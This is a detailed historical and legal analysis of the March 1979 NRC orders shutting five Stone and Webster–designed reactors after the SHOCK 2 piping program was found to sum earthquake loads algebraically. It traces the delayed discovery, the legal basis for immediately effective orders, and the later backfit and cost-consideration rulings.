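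The NRC staff at that meeting believed that both programs were acceptable and that some difference in modelling or input explained the results. This was reasonable, since Duquesne Light had reported that the two models differed in mass distribution and support stiffness. The sample run showed instead that PIPESTRESS was adding earthquake loads from different directions while keeping their positive or negative signs.

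### Why earlier checks had missed it

In 1974 Stone and Webster had carried out an "as-built" review of the piping, using PIPESTRESS to recalculate the stresses in the pipes as installed. Such a review can reveal a misplaced support or a pipe that takes a different route from the drawings, but it cannot reveal an error in the program, because the new calculation contains the same error. In the autumn of 1978 the firm reran the 1974 models with the correct valve weights, and PIPESTRESS again gave acceptable pipe stresses. The firm had also used PIPESTRESS for the as-built analyses at the other four reactors, so those reviews could not detect the error either.

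The NRC knew enough to find the error from December 1974, when it issued Regulatory Guide 1.92. Any engineer who compared SHOCK 2's method of combining directions with the guide would have seen the conflict. But the NRC told Hart that its staff did not check whether the designers of earlier plants had used unacceptable methods.

A separate effort was under way to test the programs themselves. By 1973, according to a summary that Hendrie enclosed for Dingell, the staff had noticed that applicants were using a growing number of stress programs, each of which somebody would have to examine. It decided to test them on standard problems with known solutions. The timetable shows how slowly the idea became a working check:

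- In February 1974 the staff outlined the validation programme, and in October it wrote the specification for a national laboratory to carry out. It chose Brookhaven, on Long Island.
- In fiscal 1975 the staff and the laboratory selected the problems, and in fiscal 1976 Brookhaven began solving them with SAP-IV, a program from the University of California at Berkeley.
- In December 1977 two reports appeared with five problems and their solutions. The hardest was a two-loop primary piping system in an earthquake, complete with reactor vessel, steam generators and pumps.
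- In January 1978 the staff had a draft of the request that would ask applicants to solve them.

That was nine months before Stone and Webster's first call to Beaver Valley. In April 1979 Dingwell, who wrote ADLPIPE, was still waiting for the NRC to send him the five problems so that he could run the program on them. Meanwhile the staff relied on applicants to verify their own programs. The Standard Review Plan, the NRC's handbook for licensing reviews, had formally required this since 1975, but applicants used only simple test problems. Such problems could easily have missed the error in SHOCK 2, which does not show when only one direction of shaking loads a support. Even the full programme was only for applicants, so it would not have covered the five reactors, which already had their licences.

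The Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, came closest to finding the error, because its reviewers looked at how the designers of Surry combined forces. In a "design adequacy" review of thirty items in the plant, including pumps, switchgear and instruments, they judged 25 adequate and lacked the information to clear the other five. They also found that three items, including the low-head safety injection pumps, had a smaller margin against failure than normal because of errors in the stress calculations or weak testing. But they accepted the method of combining forces because they mistook it for an absolute sum. The plant's owner made no seismic modifications as a result of the study. The NRC later estimated that the newly found seismic deficiencies raised the study's core-melt probability three- to fourfold.

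The reviewers misunderstood the description of the method and had no second calculation of the same pipe. In 1978, Stone and Webster had results from two programs for the same pipes, and the results differed.

### Where the five months went

Hart asked the NRC to assess the reasons for any delays. The NRC answered that its staff had made persistent efforts to get information, had moved "in a manner consistent with the safety significance perceived at the time", and had acted promptly once it knew the cause. Hendrie had made much the same case to Dingell, adding that for some time the error in the program, or at least its significance, was not evident. But he also admitted that the NRC was "troubled by the length of time" the discovery and correction had taken, an admission missing from the answer to Hart.

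The dates in the chronology allow a rough accounting of the 157 days from Stone and Webster's first call to the meeting in March.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Stone and Webster and Duquesne Light discuss the problem before telling the NRC | 2–25 October | 23 |
| The NRC waits for Duquesne Light's full report | 25 October–6 December | 42 |
| The inspector studies the report and takes his doubts to Reactor Regulation | 6–22 December | 16 |
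| The question passes between NRC offices | 22 December–1 March | 69 |
| The NRC asks for a computer run and examines one | 1–8 March | 7 |

The NRC has a good defence for its conduct up to 22 December. Duquesne Light had reported a small problem, withdrawn the report, and then announced that it had fixed the problem, so the paperwork would have supported an inspector who accepted this. On 8 March the staff expected to find an input error, which shows that even the specialists did not suspect the program itself.

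The justification for waiting is much weaker after 22 December. The NRC's own engineers had by then agreed that there might be a problem, and the January memorandum contained the right question. The staff saw little safety significance during those ten weeks partly because nobody had yet examined the method, so that view can hardly justify the wait. The final step was also quick, since the NRC had its answer a week after Wigginton asked to see a computer run. Stone and Webster's secrecy delayed the answer by at most that week, and the firm had offered from the start to show the codes in Boston.

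The time the companies took raised the question of whether they had complied with a federal regulation, 10 CFR Part 21. It requires nuclear plant licensees, and the firms that design and supply the plants, to notify the NRC promptly when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. Stone and Webster knew by 6 December at the latest that its two programs summed forces differently. It is harder to establish whether the company knew this was a defect, because it maintained that the older method was acceptable.

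Hendrie told Dingell that the Office of Inspection and Enforcement had made a special inspection in May 1979 into a possible violation, and promised him the report when it became available. This was probably the NRC special inspection at Stone & Webster that the firm's letter to Denton, *Documents Requested by Mr. Uldis Potapovs* (1979), dates to 1–4 May. Potapovs, who headed the NRC branch that inspected suppliers, had asked for copies of the firm's proprietary procedures.

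A different team was in Boston the following week. *Report No. 99900509/79-02* (Costello and Brown, 1979) covers Stone and Webster's quality-assurance programme, including how the firm chose and instructed its suppliers. NRC's *Notice of Deviation* (1979) lists five documents that lacked the required duplicate in the firm's record centre, including one on seismic piping analysis with a program called SHOCK 3. The inspectors also doubted that the firm required its suppliers to find the causes of serious quality problems promptly, but none of this concerned Part 21.

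It is unclear whether the special inspection found a violation. The NRC did not mention it when answering Hart's question about the delays. Stone and Webster had written procedures, dated October 1979, for reporting problems and identifying defects. NRC inspectors consulted them in 1980 when examining whether another piping stress problem, in Surry's reactor purification system, should have been reported under the same rule.

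## From diagnosis to shutdown, 8 to 13 March 1979

The NRC issued the shutdown orders five days after the meeting of Thursday 8 March. In between, Stone and Webster recalculated part of Beaver Valley's piping with the newer method, and the NRC staff concluded from the results that the error mattered. The NRC's accounts of that weekend include no new results for the other four reactors.

### Thursday to Tuesday

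The engineers who had examined the sample run told their managers at once, and the managers met Duquesne Light and Stone and Webster the same day. According to the NRC chronology, the managers asked Stone and Webster to identify the plants and systems involved and the inadequacies to expect, and to do a reanalysis that would confirm safe operation. Nobody had definite answers yet, though the firm had already run three of Beaver Valley's piping systems through the newer program. The NRC explained in a public notice in May that the staff expected to find excessive stress mainly in the pipe supports, but that stresses in the pipes had also risen significantly. It classed the error as an "abnormal occurrence", its term for an event significant to public health and safety.

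On Friday Stone and Webster named FitzPatrick, Maine Yankee and the two Surry units as plants with the same problem, and the NRC telephoned their owners. The staff searched the agency's records for other users of the technique. Hendrie heard about the problem that day. The NRC sent three people to Boston to review results as they came out, and Duquesne Light sent eight to help speed up the work. The utility took Beaver Valley off power, with the agreement of its Offsite Safety Review Committee, and held it in hot standby for the weekend while waiting for more analysis. In hot standby a reactor generates no electricity, but its coolant stays hot and under pressure.

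On Saturday Stone and Webster used its computer only for the stress calculations, and its staff worked extended hours to process the output. An assistant director from the NRC went to Boston to coordinate the review. NRC headquarters staff called the reactor manufacturers to make sure that no other piping program of the period added loads with their signs. The chronology does not give the manufacturers' answers, but by June replies to a wider survey had shown that about two dozen plants had used some form of this algebraic summation. Headquarters also considered its options that Saturday and drafted papers for whatever action the Beaver Valley results might justify.

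The first of those results arrived on Sunday. They showed problems in the pipes themselves, which were more serious than problems in the supports. If one support fails, its neighbours may take up the load and keep the pipe whole, but a crack in an overstressed pipe lets the water out. The NRC called the utilities' top managers to make sure they were looking for weak points at every plant. On Monday the staff in Boston confirmed that pipe stresses were above the allowable level and judged them unacceptable. The NRC arranged a briefing for the commissioners and warned all the licensees that a decision was coming.

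### The commissioners concur

Denton proposed the orders on Tuesday and the Commission concurred. The chronology records no vote or remark by any of the five commissioners (Hendrie, Victor Gilinsky, Richard Kennedy, Peter Bradford and John Ahearne). They also had a legal reason to say little afterwards, because the licensees could ask for a hearing and the case might come back to the commissioners to judge. Hendrie told Dingell that a court could send a decision back to the agency if officials, while the case was still before them, had explained to Congress how and why they reached it.

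Ahearne left the best record of an individual view. On 14 March, the day after the orders, he sent the staff five questions, most of them about ways to soften the shutdown. He asked whether the plants could run at times of peak demand and whether repairs could wait for routine maintenance. He also asked how conservative Stone and Webster's new program already was, since it apparently took the peak values of all the shocks without following them through time. If the program overstated the loads, some of the overstress it reported might not be real. The questions show that he saw room for something less than a full shutdown, though not that he opposed the orders.

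Denton explained the shutdowns to the public. An Associated Press story in the Fort Myers News-Press, *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), reported his warning that the plants would probably be closed for a month or more, which could cause local power shortages and higher electricity prices. According to the story, the plants had to close within 48 hours unless their owners could prove that the piping would survive an earthquake, and Denton saw no chance that they could do so in time. The orders themselves contained no such exception. Denton's order for Surry 1 gave the licensee twenty days to file an answer but required cold shutdown within 48 hours regardless.

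On 16 March, the Senate Subcommittee on Nuclear Regulation held a hearing on the orders (*Nuclear powerplant shutdowns*, 1979).

### Reruns for one plant, an inference about four

All the direct evidence came from Beaver Valley, and it was incomplete. According to Kenneke, Stone and Webster had used SHOCK 2 on 69 of the plant's piping systems, and the weekend's reruns covered only some of them. The NRC's May notice gave no total for the failures. It reported that a number of systems exceeded the allowable stress in the SSE, that a few exceeded it even in the smaller OBE, and that results were still incomplete on 12 March. In a 23 March notice to other licence holders, the NRC reported "several instances" of pipe stress beyond the limits.

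For the other four reactors, the staff relied on a two-step inference. The first step, which is hard to dispute, was that Stone and Webster had used SHOCK 2 at all five plants, so all their calculations contained the same mistake.

The second step, inferring from the mistaken calculation that pipes were overstressed, is much less certain. The size of the error varied from pipe to pipe, and whether the corrected load exceeded the limit depended on how much spare capacity the designers had left. A plant on rock with a small design earthquake might pass a recalculation that a plant on soil would fail. Maine Yankee was on rock and had a small design earthquake, and within weeks its owner reported that the new calculations showed no need for modifications.

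The staff's wording reflected this difference. In the Beaver Valley order, the NRC wrote that the potential for serious adverse effects "is sufficiently widespread" that the protection given by duplicate safety systems may be compromised. The Surry orders use "could be" instead of "is" in the same sentence. Ten days later the agency called its conclusion about the five plants one that it "would be prudent to assume".

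The orders therefore depended on the lack of any valid calculation showing that pipes at Surry, FitzPatrick and Maine Yankee would hold in an earthquake, not on a finding that they would fail. General Design Criterion 2 required the licensees to be able to show that the pipes would hold. Producing the calculations took far more than a weekend. Kenneke's April figures give 48 computer analyses for Surry, 95 for FitzPatrick and five for Maine Yankee, and by 30 March FitzPatrick's owner had completed only 14.

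The staff treated the Beaver Valley results as an example of what the error could do to a Stone and Webster plant. This was reasonable up to a point, since the firm had designed all five plants with the same methods. But Beaver Valley was only one plant, chosen because the discrepancy had turned up there, and it stood on soil. The staff could not tell from its results whether Maine Yankee was better or worse off.

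### One earthquake, two failures

Stopping a reactor within two days was urgent because, as Denton told the company president in Maine, one earthquake could cause an accident and also disable the emergency systems. A gap in the paperwork would not by itself have justified such a quick shutdown.

In its May notice, the NRC connected this risk to the calculated results. Some of the systems with excessive stress were part of the reactor coolant boundary, and the error also affected systems needed after a loss-of-coolant accident. Shaking might also damage pumps, valves and other essential equipment. The staff's secondary concern was that the plant might lack adequate long-term cooling even if no coolant pipe broke.

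The case for shutdown also depended on the size of the earthquake. The OBE is the more likely of the two design earthquakes, though NRC seismologists expected one only every 200 to 400 years at an eastern site. Because some calculated stresses exceeded the limit even for the OBE, the staff described the triggering earthquake as "of not extremely low likelihood", and Denton used the same phrase in his reply to the company president.

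This reasoning has a gap. Only a few systems exceeded the limit in the OBE, the smaller and more likely earthquake, and the notice does not identify them. For the OBE to cause both failures, those few would have had to include a pipe that held the coolant in and enough of the emergency systems to leave the core without water. The notice establishes that both kinds of piping were affected in the calculations as a whole, so it supports the argument best for the larger, rarer earthquake.

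A pipe stressed beyond the allowable level might well have held. Denton told a congressional subcommittee on 21 March that designers add safety margins at many stages, which makes nuclear plants stronger than their design earthquake requires. He said engineers design hospitals, schools and large apartment buildings to criteria 8 to 20 times less conservative for the same ground acceleration. A structure can also lose individual members without collapsing, because the others take up the load.

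The plants may well have had enough reserve strength left despite the error, but nobody could show this in March 1979. Designers include the reserve to cover what they don't know about earthquakes and materials, and the error had removed an unknown part of it at an unknown number of places. Denton also acknowledged that engineers do not usually measure the reserve in a finished plant, because the reanalysis would cost more than it could save. The staff therefore had no figure for the reserve to compare with the overstress.

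### The alternatives

After the shutdown, witnesses for Stone and Webster told congressional committees that the Commission had had other safe choices. Dingell listed three of these choices in a letter of 23 March, and Hendrie answered in his letter of 27 June.

The first was to run the plants at reduced power. Hendrie replied that this would reduce the energy stored in the core but leave system temperatures and pressures unchanged, so the stresses in the piping would be no lower and an earthquake would be just as likely to cause an accident. He was right about the chance of a break but said little about what would follow one. A core that has been running at half power produces roughly half as much decay heat after it shuts down, so the emergency cooling would have less heat to remove. Since the staff feared that emergency cooling would be lost altogether, reduced power would have given the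 operators more time but would not have solved the problem.

Hendrie's reasoning also applies to Beaver Valley, which was in hot standby that weekend. It implies that an earthquake was no less likely to break one of the plant's pipes than if the plant had been running.

Stone and Webster's witnesses also proposed an earthquake watch. Hendrie answered that nobody could forecast the time, place or strength of an earthquake accurately enough, and that even a successful watch could do little to help a plant withstand the shaking. The first objection is enough to reject the proposal, but the second is weaker, because a reliable warning of a day or two would have allowed an operator to reach cold shutdown before the earthquake.

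The third proposal was to put more staff on duty at the plants. Hendrie thought that extra staff would make little difference during an earthquake, since the control room operators could shut the reactor down by hand as soon as the ground moved, and automatic systems would shut it down if the earthquake caused damage. He conceded that extra staff might help afterwards if the damage threatened the cooling of the core, but said that nobody could readily establish how much. He concluded that none of the three measures would have corrected the possible deficiency or made the plants better able to withstand an earthquake.

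This correspondence was written after the decision. The chronology mentions the options that staff explored on 10 March but does not list them, so it is unclear whether the commissioners considered reduced power or extra staffing before they concurred.

Ahearne's questions came closer to a workable compromise than the three proposals because he asked about partial or delayed repairs. But such repairs required knowing the plants' weak points, and nobody knew them yet. When the staff answered on 12 April, it still had no firm information on whether any of the plants would need physical changes, so it could not say which repairs might safely wait. The NRC's lawyers saw wide latitude in setting a repair schedule, but only for a plant that could run in the meantime without undue risk. In March the staff had no basis for saying that any of the five could.

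The Commission could have issued a narrower order on the evidence it had, though the NRC papers do not discuss one. It could have stopped Beaver Valley and Surry, where the link was closest, and given the other two owners a short deadline to rerun the calculations for their most important pipes. That would have fitted the strength of the evidence better, but it would also have left two reactors running on calculations the agency knew to be wrong.

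### Which reactors were running

News reports and later retellings give the impression that the NRC stopped five working reactors. The Associated Press reported the shutdown of five large plants with a combined capacity of 4,107 megawatts. Devanney writes in *without regard to economic and social*, a blog post critical of the NRC, that the orders took 4.025 gigawatts off line. The NRC's own summary for other licence holders gave the same impression by referring to orders for five reactors to shut down within 48 hours.

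Beaver Valley 1 and Surry 2 were already off line when Denton signed the orders, so at most three of the five reactors could have been generating electricity.

| Reactor | State on 13 March | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver Valley 1 | Off power since 9 March | The order refers to the "present suspension" of operation |
| Surry 2 | Off for steam generator work | The order and the May notice both mention the outage |
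| FitzPatrick | Probably running | It ran at 72 percent of capacity in January and 91 percent in February |
| Surry 1 | Probably running | The order calls for an orderly suspension of operation to begin |
| Maine Yankee | Probably running | Its owner reported burning oil to replace its output |

The evidence that Maine Yankee was running is the weakest, because it consists of the cost of replacement power, and Duquesne Light also counted that cost for Beaver Valley, which was already shut down. But when the NRC listed the plants in May, it identified only Surry 2 as having been in an extended outage before the orders. If Maine Yankee, FitzPatrick and Surry 1 were all running, the orders stopped about 2,400 megawatts of generation, about 60 percent of the five reactors' combined capacity.

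The order had no immediate effect on the electricity supply from Surry 2, which was already shut down, but it added a condition for restarting the reactor. Hendrie told Representative Paul Trible of Virginia in June that the owner was replacing the steam generators and expected to finish in the autumn. The owner planned to finish reanalysing Unit 1 before starting on Unit 2.

The case of Beaver Valley is less clear. Its safety committee had recommended cold shutdown after seeing Stone and Webster's data, and Duquesne Light ordered the plant shut down before the NRC reached its final decision. But the NRC had warned every licensee on Monday that a decision was pending, so the utility may have been anticipating an order as well as responding to the data. After the NRC issued its order, the utility could no longer restart the plant solely because it was satisfied with the results.

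On 14 March all the licensees confirmed by telephone that they had received their orders and told the NRC when each plant would be cold. The last of the five was due to reach 200 degrees Fahrenheit or less by 10.40 p.m. on 15 March.

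## The legal power behind the orders

Denton issued five orders to show cause, one for each reactor. In an order to show cause, the NRC names an action it intends to impose and requires the licensee to explain why the NRC should not impose it. Denton made the main part of the action, the suspension of operation, effective immediately, so the licensees had to shut down before they could contest it.

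### The FitzPatrick order, clause by clause

Denton addressed the FitzPatrick order to the Power Authority of the State of New York. After a summary of the faulty program and the weekend's review in Boston, he required the Power Authority to show cause:

- why it should not reanalyse the piping of all potentially affected safety systems with a program that does not combine loads algebraically
- why it should not make any modifications that the reanalysis showed to be necessary
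- why it should not suspend operation until it had done both

In a surviving draft of the covering letter, Denton told the Power Authority that it had to perform the analyses and modifications before it could get approval to restart. In the letter he sent, he told it to show cause why it should not perform them. The Surry letter underwent the same change. The new wording fits the legal form better, because a show-cause order lets the licensee object. It made little practical difference, since a licensee that refused to redo the calculations could not have run its reactor.

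The orders took effect immediately because Denton determined, in a single sentence, that "the public health and safety or interest" required it. He ordered each reactor to be in cold shutdown until the Commission issued a further order, and gave licensees 48 hours from receipt to comply, except at Surry 2, which was already shut down. Completing the work would not end a shutdown automatically, because the NRC still had to release the plant.

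The Power Authority had twenty days, until 2 April, to answer in writing under oath. If it failed to answer, Denton would suspend all activities under the licence without further notice. Within the same twenty days, the Power Authority or any "interested person" could request a hearing. This reflects section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires the NRC to grant a hearing, on request, to anyone whose interest a licence suspension may affect, so a neighbour of the plant could qualify as well as its owner.

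Denton limited any hearing to whether operation should stay suspended until the licensee had reanalysed the piping correctly and made any changes needed to meet the engineering code. A neighbour could not use the hearing to challenge the plant's emergency plans, and the wording left a utility little room to argue that its customers needed the electricity.

To restart, a licensee had to show by reanalysis that every affected safety system conformed to General Design Criterion 2 and correct any component that deviated from the code. Denton set no schedule and prescribed no particular program. According to Kenneke, the licensees at first interpreted the order narrowly and reanalysed only the systems that Stone and Webster had originally analysed with SHOCK 2.

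### The statute and the regulations

Denton cited the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and Parts 2 and 50 of the NRC's regulations without naming any section. Section 161 of the Act empowers the Commission to issue orders, including orders to "minimize danger to life or property". Section 186 lets the Commission revoke a licence if it learns of conditions that would have justified refusing to grant it. Under Section 182, the Commission may grant a licence only if the plant will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety.

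Congress did not define "adequate protection." In *Adequate Protection of the Health and Safety of the Public* (October 1979), the NRC's General Counsel, Leonard Bickwit, traced the phrase through the Act's history and the court decisions. He concluded that it did not mean zero risk and that the courts had left the Commission considerable discretion to decide how much protection was enough.

Part 50 contains the technical requirements, including General Design Criterion 2, and Part 2 contains the procedures, including § 2.202, which covers orders. According to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), § 2.202 had provided for immediately effective orders since 1962, and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, expressly authorises them. The Act normally entitles a licensee to written notice and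 a chance to comply before an agency suspends its licence, except in cases of wilful misconduct or where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. Denton relied on public health and safety and accused nobody of wilful misconduct.

On 20 March another NRC director used the same power against a company that had tried to give up its licence for a radioactive waste site at Sheffield, Illinois. The company argued that the site was not dangerous and that the NRC had no authority to hold it to the licence. The director ordered it to show cause why it should not resume its responsibilities, and to resume them immediately in the meantime.

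Until 1991 the NRC's regulations authorised orders only to licensees. Denton therefore could not order Stone and Webster to redo its calculations, although the firm had written the program and made the error. He had to issue the orders to the firm's clients, who then depended on its engineers in Boston.

The licensees could also have objected that the NRC was changing its mind. Beaver Valley's application for an operating licence had specified the faulty program, as the NRC acknowledged in its order for that plant, and the NRC had granted the licence. Requiring a licensed plant to meet a new standard is called a backfit. The backfit rule in force in 1979, § 50.109, let the Commission demand added safety features if they would provide substantial additional protection "required for the public health and safety". Denton did not mention § 50.109. He treated algebraic summation as a failure to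 meet General Design Criterion 2, so in his view the plants were falling short of an existing requirement.

### Who had to prove what

Under the order, the Power Authority could restart FitzPatrick only by showing that the plant's pipes met the code; the NRC did not have to show that they would fail in an earthquake. For its safety piping, the licensee was in effect an applicant again, who must satisfy the regulator before a plant can run. The staff likewise insisted that the licensees prove their own analyses and fixes valid.

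The orders do not state who would have had to prove at a hearing that each order itself was justified. The procedures of the time did not include a way to challenge an order's immediate effect before the hearing on the order as a whole, but a licensee that thought the 48-hour deadline unnecessary could ask the NRC to withdraw the order. In 1992 the Commission added a procedure for challenging immediate effect early.

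The Power Authority did this on 30 March. It argued that running FitzPatrick posed no undue risk, that the region was seismically inactive, that the shutdown was doing harm, and that boiling water reactors in Japan had performed well in earthquakes. Two weeks later the plant was still shut. Kenneke told the commissioners he understood that the Power Authority was not pursuing the technical work needed to support its claim about the site, which would have required a detailed geological study there.

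The hearing right may also have affected how the utilities responded. Kenneke reported that when a pipe exceeded the limit, they ran more detailed analyses instead of committing to new hardware, apparently because they feared that a hardware change would count as a plant modification and require a hearing before restart. Utilities at other plants had sometimes preferred to strengthen the supports rather than do the extra analysis. If Kenneke's account of the motive is correct, a right meant to protect the public gave the utilities a reason to recalculate weak supports that they might otherwise have replaced.

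### What the lawyers said about cost

In his last question of 14 March, Ahearne asked how far the Commission could weigh increased demand for oil and more expensive electricity against safety. The next day, the Office of the General Counsel sent the commissioners a memorandum on economic considerations under the Atomic Energy Act, and Kenneke's April paper summarizes it. The lawyers warned that the answers were "by no means clear", but concluded that licensing and regulatory decisions must rest primarily on health and safety, and that the Commission had "no authority or competence" to consider broad economic factors such as the extra oil imports caused by shutdowns.

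They allowed the Commission to consider cost once a plant met minimum safety standards that adequately protected the public. The Commission could then reject a further safety measure that was very expensive and added little protection.

Repair schedules were more flexible. If the Commission determined that a plant could run without undue risk before all its repairs were finished, it could set a deadline and let the licensee choose when to shut down, have the work done at the next shutdown, or order it to start at once if the plant could keep running meanwhile. The Commission needed that finding before it could let the reactors run through periods of peak demand, as Ahearne had suggested.

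The staff did not try to reach that finding by weighing costs. According to Kenneke, neither the staff nor the licensees were comparing the risk of interim operation with the cost of continued shutdown, partly because the consequences of a severe earthquake were so hard to predict.

The strict position had a precedent at one of the five plants. In 1973 opponents of Maine Yankee's licence argued that some risk remained even in a plant that met every regulation, and that the licensing board had to weigh this risk against the benefits of running the plant. The agency's appeal board disagreed, reasoning that "a specific nuclear power facility is no safer because it is needed", and no more dangerous because the public could do without it. The opponents had wanted the licensing board to consider need because they thought the evidence for it was weak. In 1979 the same reasoning worked against the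 utilities, which used the need for power as a main argument.

Other precedents supported the same conclusion. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electrical Union* (1961), the Supreme Court let construction of an experimental reactor near Detroit go ahead although serious safety questions were unresolved. It relied on the government's concession that the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, could not consider the company's investment when it later decided whether the reactor could operate. In 1967 the Commission required a plant planned for Malibu, California, near an active fault, to withstand movement of the ground beneath it. Engineers did not know how to design for that, so the decision amounted to a refusal.

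Bickwit's October memorandum gave the Commission more room to consider cost than the spring advice had. The memorandum answered requests from Ahearne and from Commissioner Bradford, who had asked on 7 March, the day before the staff discovered the error, for a definition of adequate protection. Bickwit cited decisions in which courts had accepted some balancing. In *Siegel v. AEC*, for instance, a court had upheld a rule that plants need not withstand enemy attack, because requiring them to do so would stifle the civilian use of nuclear power. He concluded that the Commission had ample room to consider costs to ratepayers and the need for power, provided that safety remained its paramount consideration.

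He offered two ways to do this. The Commission could treat some risks as unacceptable regardless of cost and weigh cost only against the lesser ones, or it could give cost steadily more weight as the hazard became smaller. If the Commission openly adopted a balancing test for adequate protection, it would have to overturn the 1973 Maine Yankee decision or limit it severely. Bickwit recommended a public policy statement, submitted to Congress for approval or change.

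In a footnote to the memorandum, Bickwit wrote that a plant violating the regulations need not shut down immediately unless the Commission judged that the hazards of continued operation outweighed the effects on ratepayers and energy supply. The spring advice had allowed interim operation only where there was no undue risk. Applied to the March orders, the footnote would have let the Commission weigh the risk at the five plants against the loss of their electricity. But Bickwit admitted that the Commission had never said it had such discretion, and the case law he cited was mixed, so a decision based on that discretion could easily have ended up in court.

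### The backfit rule and the 1987 decision

The courts later settled the central disagreement in a way closer to the spring advice than to Bickwit's October view. In 1985 the Commission rewrote the backfit rule. Before the staff could require a change to a licensed plant, they now had to show that the change would substantially increase protection and that its cost was justified. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that had long criticised the NRC's safety regulation, sued.

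In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit struck the rule down because its wording allowed the Commission to consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The court held that section 182 forbids this, in setting the standard and in enforcing it. If a plant falls below adequate protection, the Commission must require the fix whatever it costs. Section 161 lets the Commission consider cost for improvements beyond that level. The court agreed that adequate protection does not mean absolute safety and left the Commission to decide, by expert judgement, how much protection is adequate.

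The Commission issued a corrected rule in 1988, and the same court upheld it in 1989. The rule kept the cost test for improvements but exempted changes needed for adequate protection or to bring a plant into compliance with its licence, the regulations or its written commitments.

The March 1979 orders would probably have qualified for both the compliance exemption and the adequate-protection exemption, though the first is open to argument. When the Commission created the compliance exemption in 1985, it said the exemption was meant for licensees who had failed to meet known standards through an omission or a mistake of fact. A new staff interpretation of what counts as compliance would not qualify. The orders' description of algebraic summation fits a mistake, but the NRC later admitted to Hart that the method was once the state of the art, and a utility could have used that admission to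 argue that the standard had changed. The adequate-protection exemption would have been easier to defend, because Denton's order was already based on the claim that one earthquake might defeat several safety systems together.

### What commissioners could tell Congress

The commissioners also had to be careful what they said in public, because a hearing might bring the orders back before them. But section 202 of the Atomic Energy Act required them to keep Congress "fully and currently informed", and several committees wanted explanations.

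Agency lawyers call the constraint the Pillsbury doctrine, after *Pillsbury v. FTC* (1966). While the Federal Trade Commission's merger case against Pillsbury, a flour company, was pending, senators questioned the commission's chairman about the agency's reasoning in it. A federal appeals court set aside the eventual order against Pillsbury because the questioning had denied the company a fair hearing.

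In his June letter to Dingell, who had raised the matter himself, NRC chairman Hendrie passed on his lawyers' reading of these cases. He wrote that, apart from the danger of explaining a pending decision, a court may return a case to an agency if Congress has made officials prejudge it, or if congressional pressure has led the agency to base its decision partly on factors it would not ordinarily consider. In one case he cited, *D.C. Federation of Civic Associations v. Volpe*, a congressman had held up money for Washington's subway until the Transportation Department approved a bridge. Other decisions allowed a court to disqualify an official whose public statements made it appear that the official had prejudged a case.

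This made the legal limits on considering cost more important. The General Counsel had advised in the spring that the Commission had no authority to consider oil imports. If members of Congress had persuaded the Commission to reopen the plants to save oil, an opponent of restart could have asked a court to set the decision aside on that ground.

The doctrine did not silence the commissioners completely. In his letter, Hendrie rejected in detail the alternatives that Stone and Webster's witnesses had proposed, which came close to arguing the merits of the orders. He told Dingell he had been advised that the Commission's appearances before Congress should not prevent it from acting on later staff recommendations.

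### The rule on immediately effective orders now

The NRC no longer combines a demand for an explanation with a command to act. *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders*, by the Commission's secretary, Samuel Chilk, recorded the commissioners' approval of this change before the 1991 rewrite. They agreed to separate orders that can affect a licence from "mere demands for information", which need not carry a right to a hearing. The rewrite also extended the power to issue orders to cover unlicensed people and firms whose conduct falls within the NRC's jurisdiction. The agency could now address an order to a designer such as Stone and Webster if the designer's conduct met that condition.

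The current test for making an order effective immediately is much the same as the one Denton applied. *§ 2.202 Orders*, as published on 9 July 2026 in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations, lets the Commission do so if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if a violation was wilful. The Commission must give its reasons. The order may rest on an alleged violation or on "potentially hazardous conditions", so the NRC does not have to prove that the licensee broke a rule. The licensee still has twenty days to answer unless the order sets another period.

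The main addition since 1979 is that a licensee can move to set aside an order's immediate effect as soon as it receives the order. The licensee must present affidavits or other evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC staff has five days to respond, and it must persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the order and its immediate effect. The NRC wrote in 1992 that the officer should generally rule within 15 days. In 2015 it confirmed that the burden is divided this way and that the officer may hear live witnesses, and described both as existing practice.

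In 2005 a licensing board defined adequate evidence as reliable, probative and substantial evidence that need not amount to a preponderance, so the staff does not have to show that its case is more likely true than not. Denton's inference from the Beaver Valley results to FitzPatrick would probably have met this standard, though a licensee could have argued that a problem the order said "may be anticipated" was still only a suspicion.

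Even a successful challenge would not have kept FitzPatrick running, because the reactor would have been in cold shutdown well before anyone ruled. The presiding officer may not stay an immediately effective order while a motion against it is pending, and a ruling against immediate effect goes to the Commission and has no force until the Commission acts.

The NRC's power to issue orders has changed little, although the agency has been revising its procedures since President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 called for a wholesale revision of its regulations. In November 2025 the agency removed a number of procedural provisions without a comment period. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) groups the deletions into hearing procedures, claims against the government and the handling of confidential information. The NRC (2025) said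 the rule did not change the substantive responsibilities of anyone it regulates. The published amendment history of § 2.202 does not list the rule.

The history of § 2.202 lists an amendment of 30 March 2026. It most likely added references to Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules for reactors, to the clause requiring orders that impose a backfit to also satisfy the backfit rules. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in effect since 15 May, concerns the hearings the agency must hold before granting certain licences, and it did not amend § 2.202.

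In 1979 "any interested person" could request a hearing within twenty days. Today a person other than the recipient of the order must also meet the requirements of § 2.309, the NRC's general rule for admitting people to its proceedings. In March 2026 the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* proposed changes to how the agency conducts disputed licensing cases. If the final version tightens § 2.309 for all proceedings, a plant's neighbours will find it harder to get a hearing on a shutdown order, even if the text of § 2.202 stays the same.

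## How large the danger was and what the shutdown cost

Denton justified the orders by what an earthquake could do to the plants, without giving figures for how likely one was or what the lost electricity would cost. The NRC's policy staff estimated the cost of replacement power within two days afterwards, and Denton gave senators some earthquake probabilities on 27 March. The agency reworked both sets of figures when it answered Senator Hart's questions.

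### How often the design earthquakes might come

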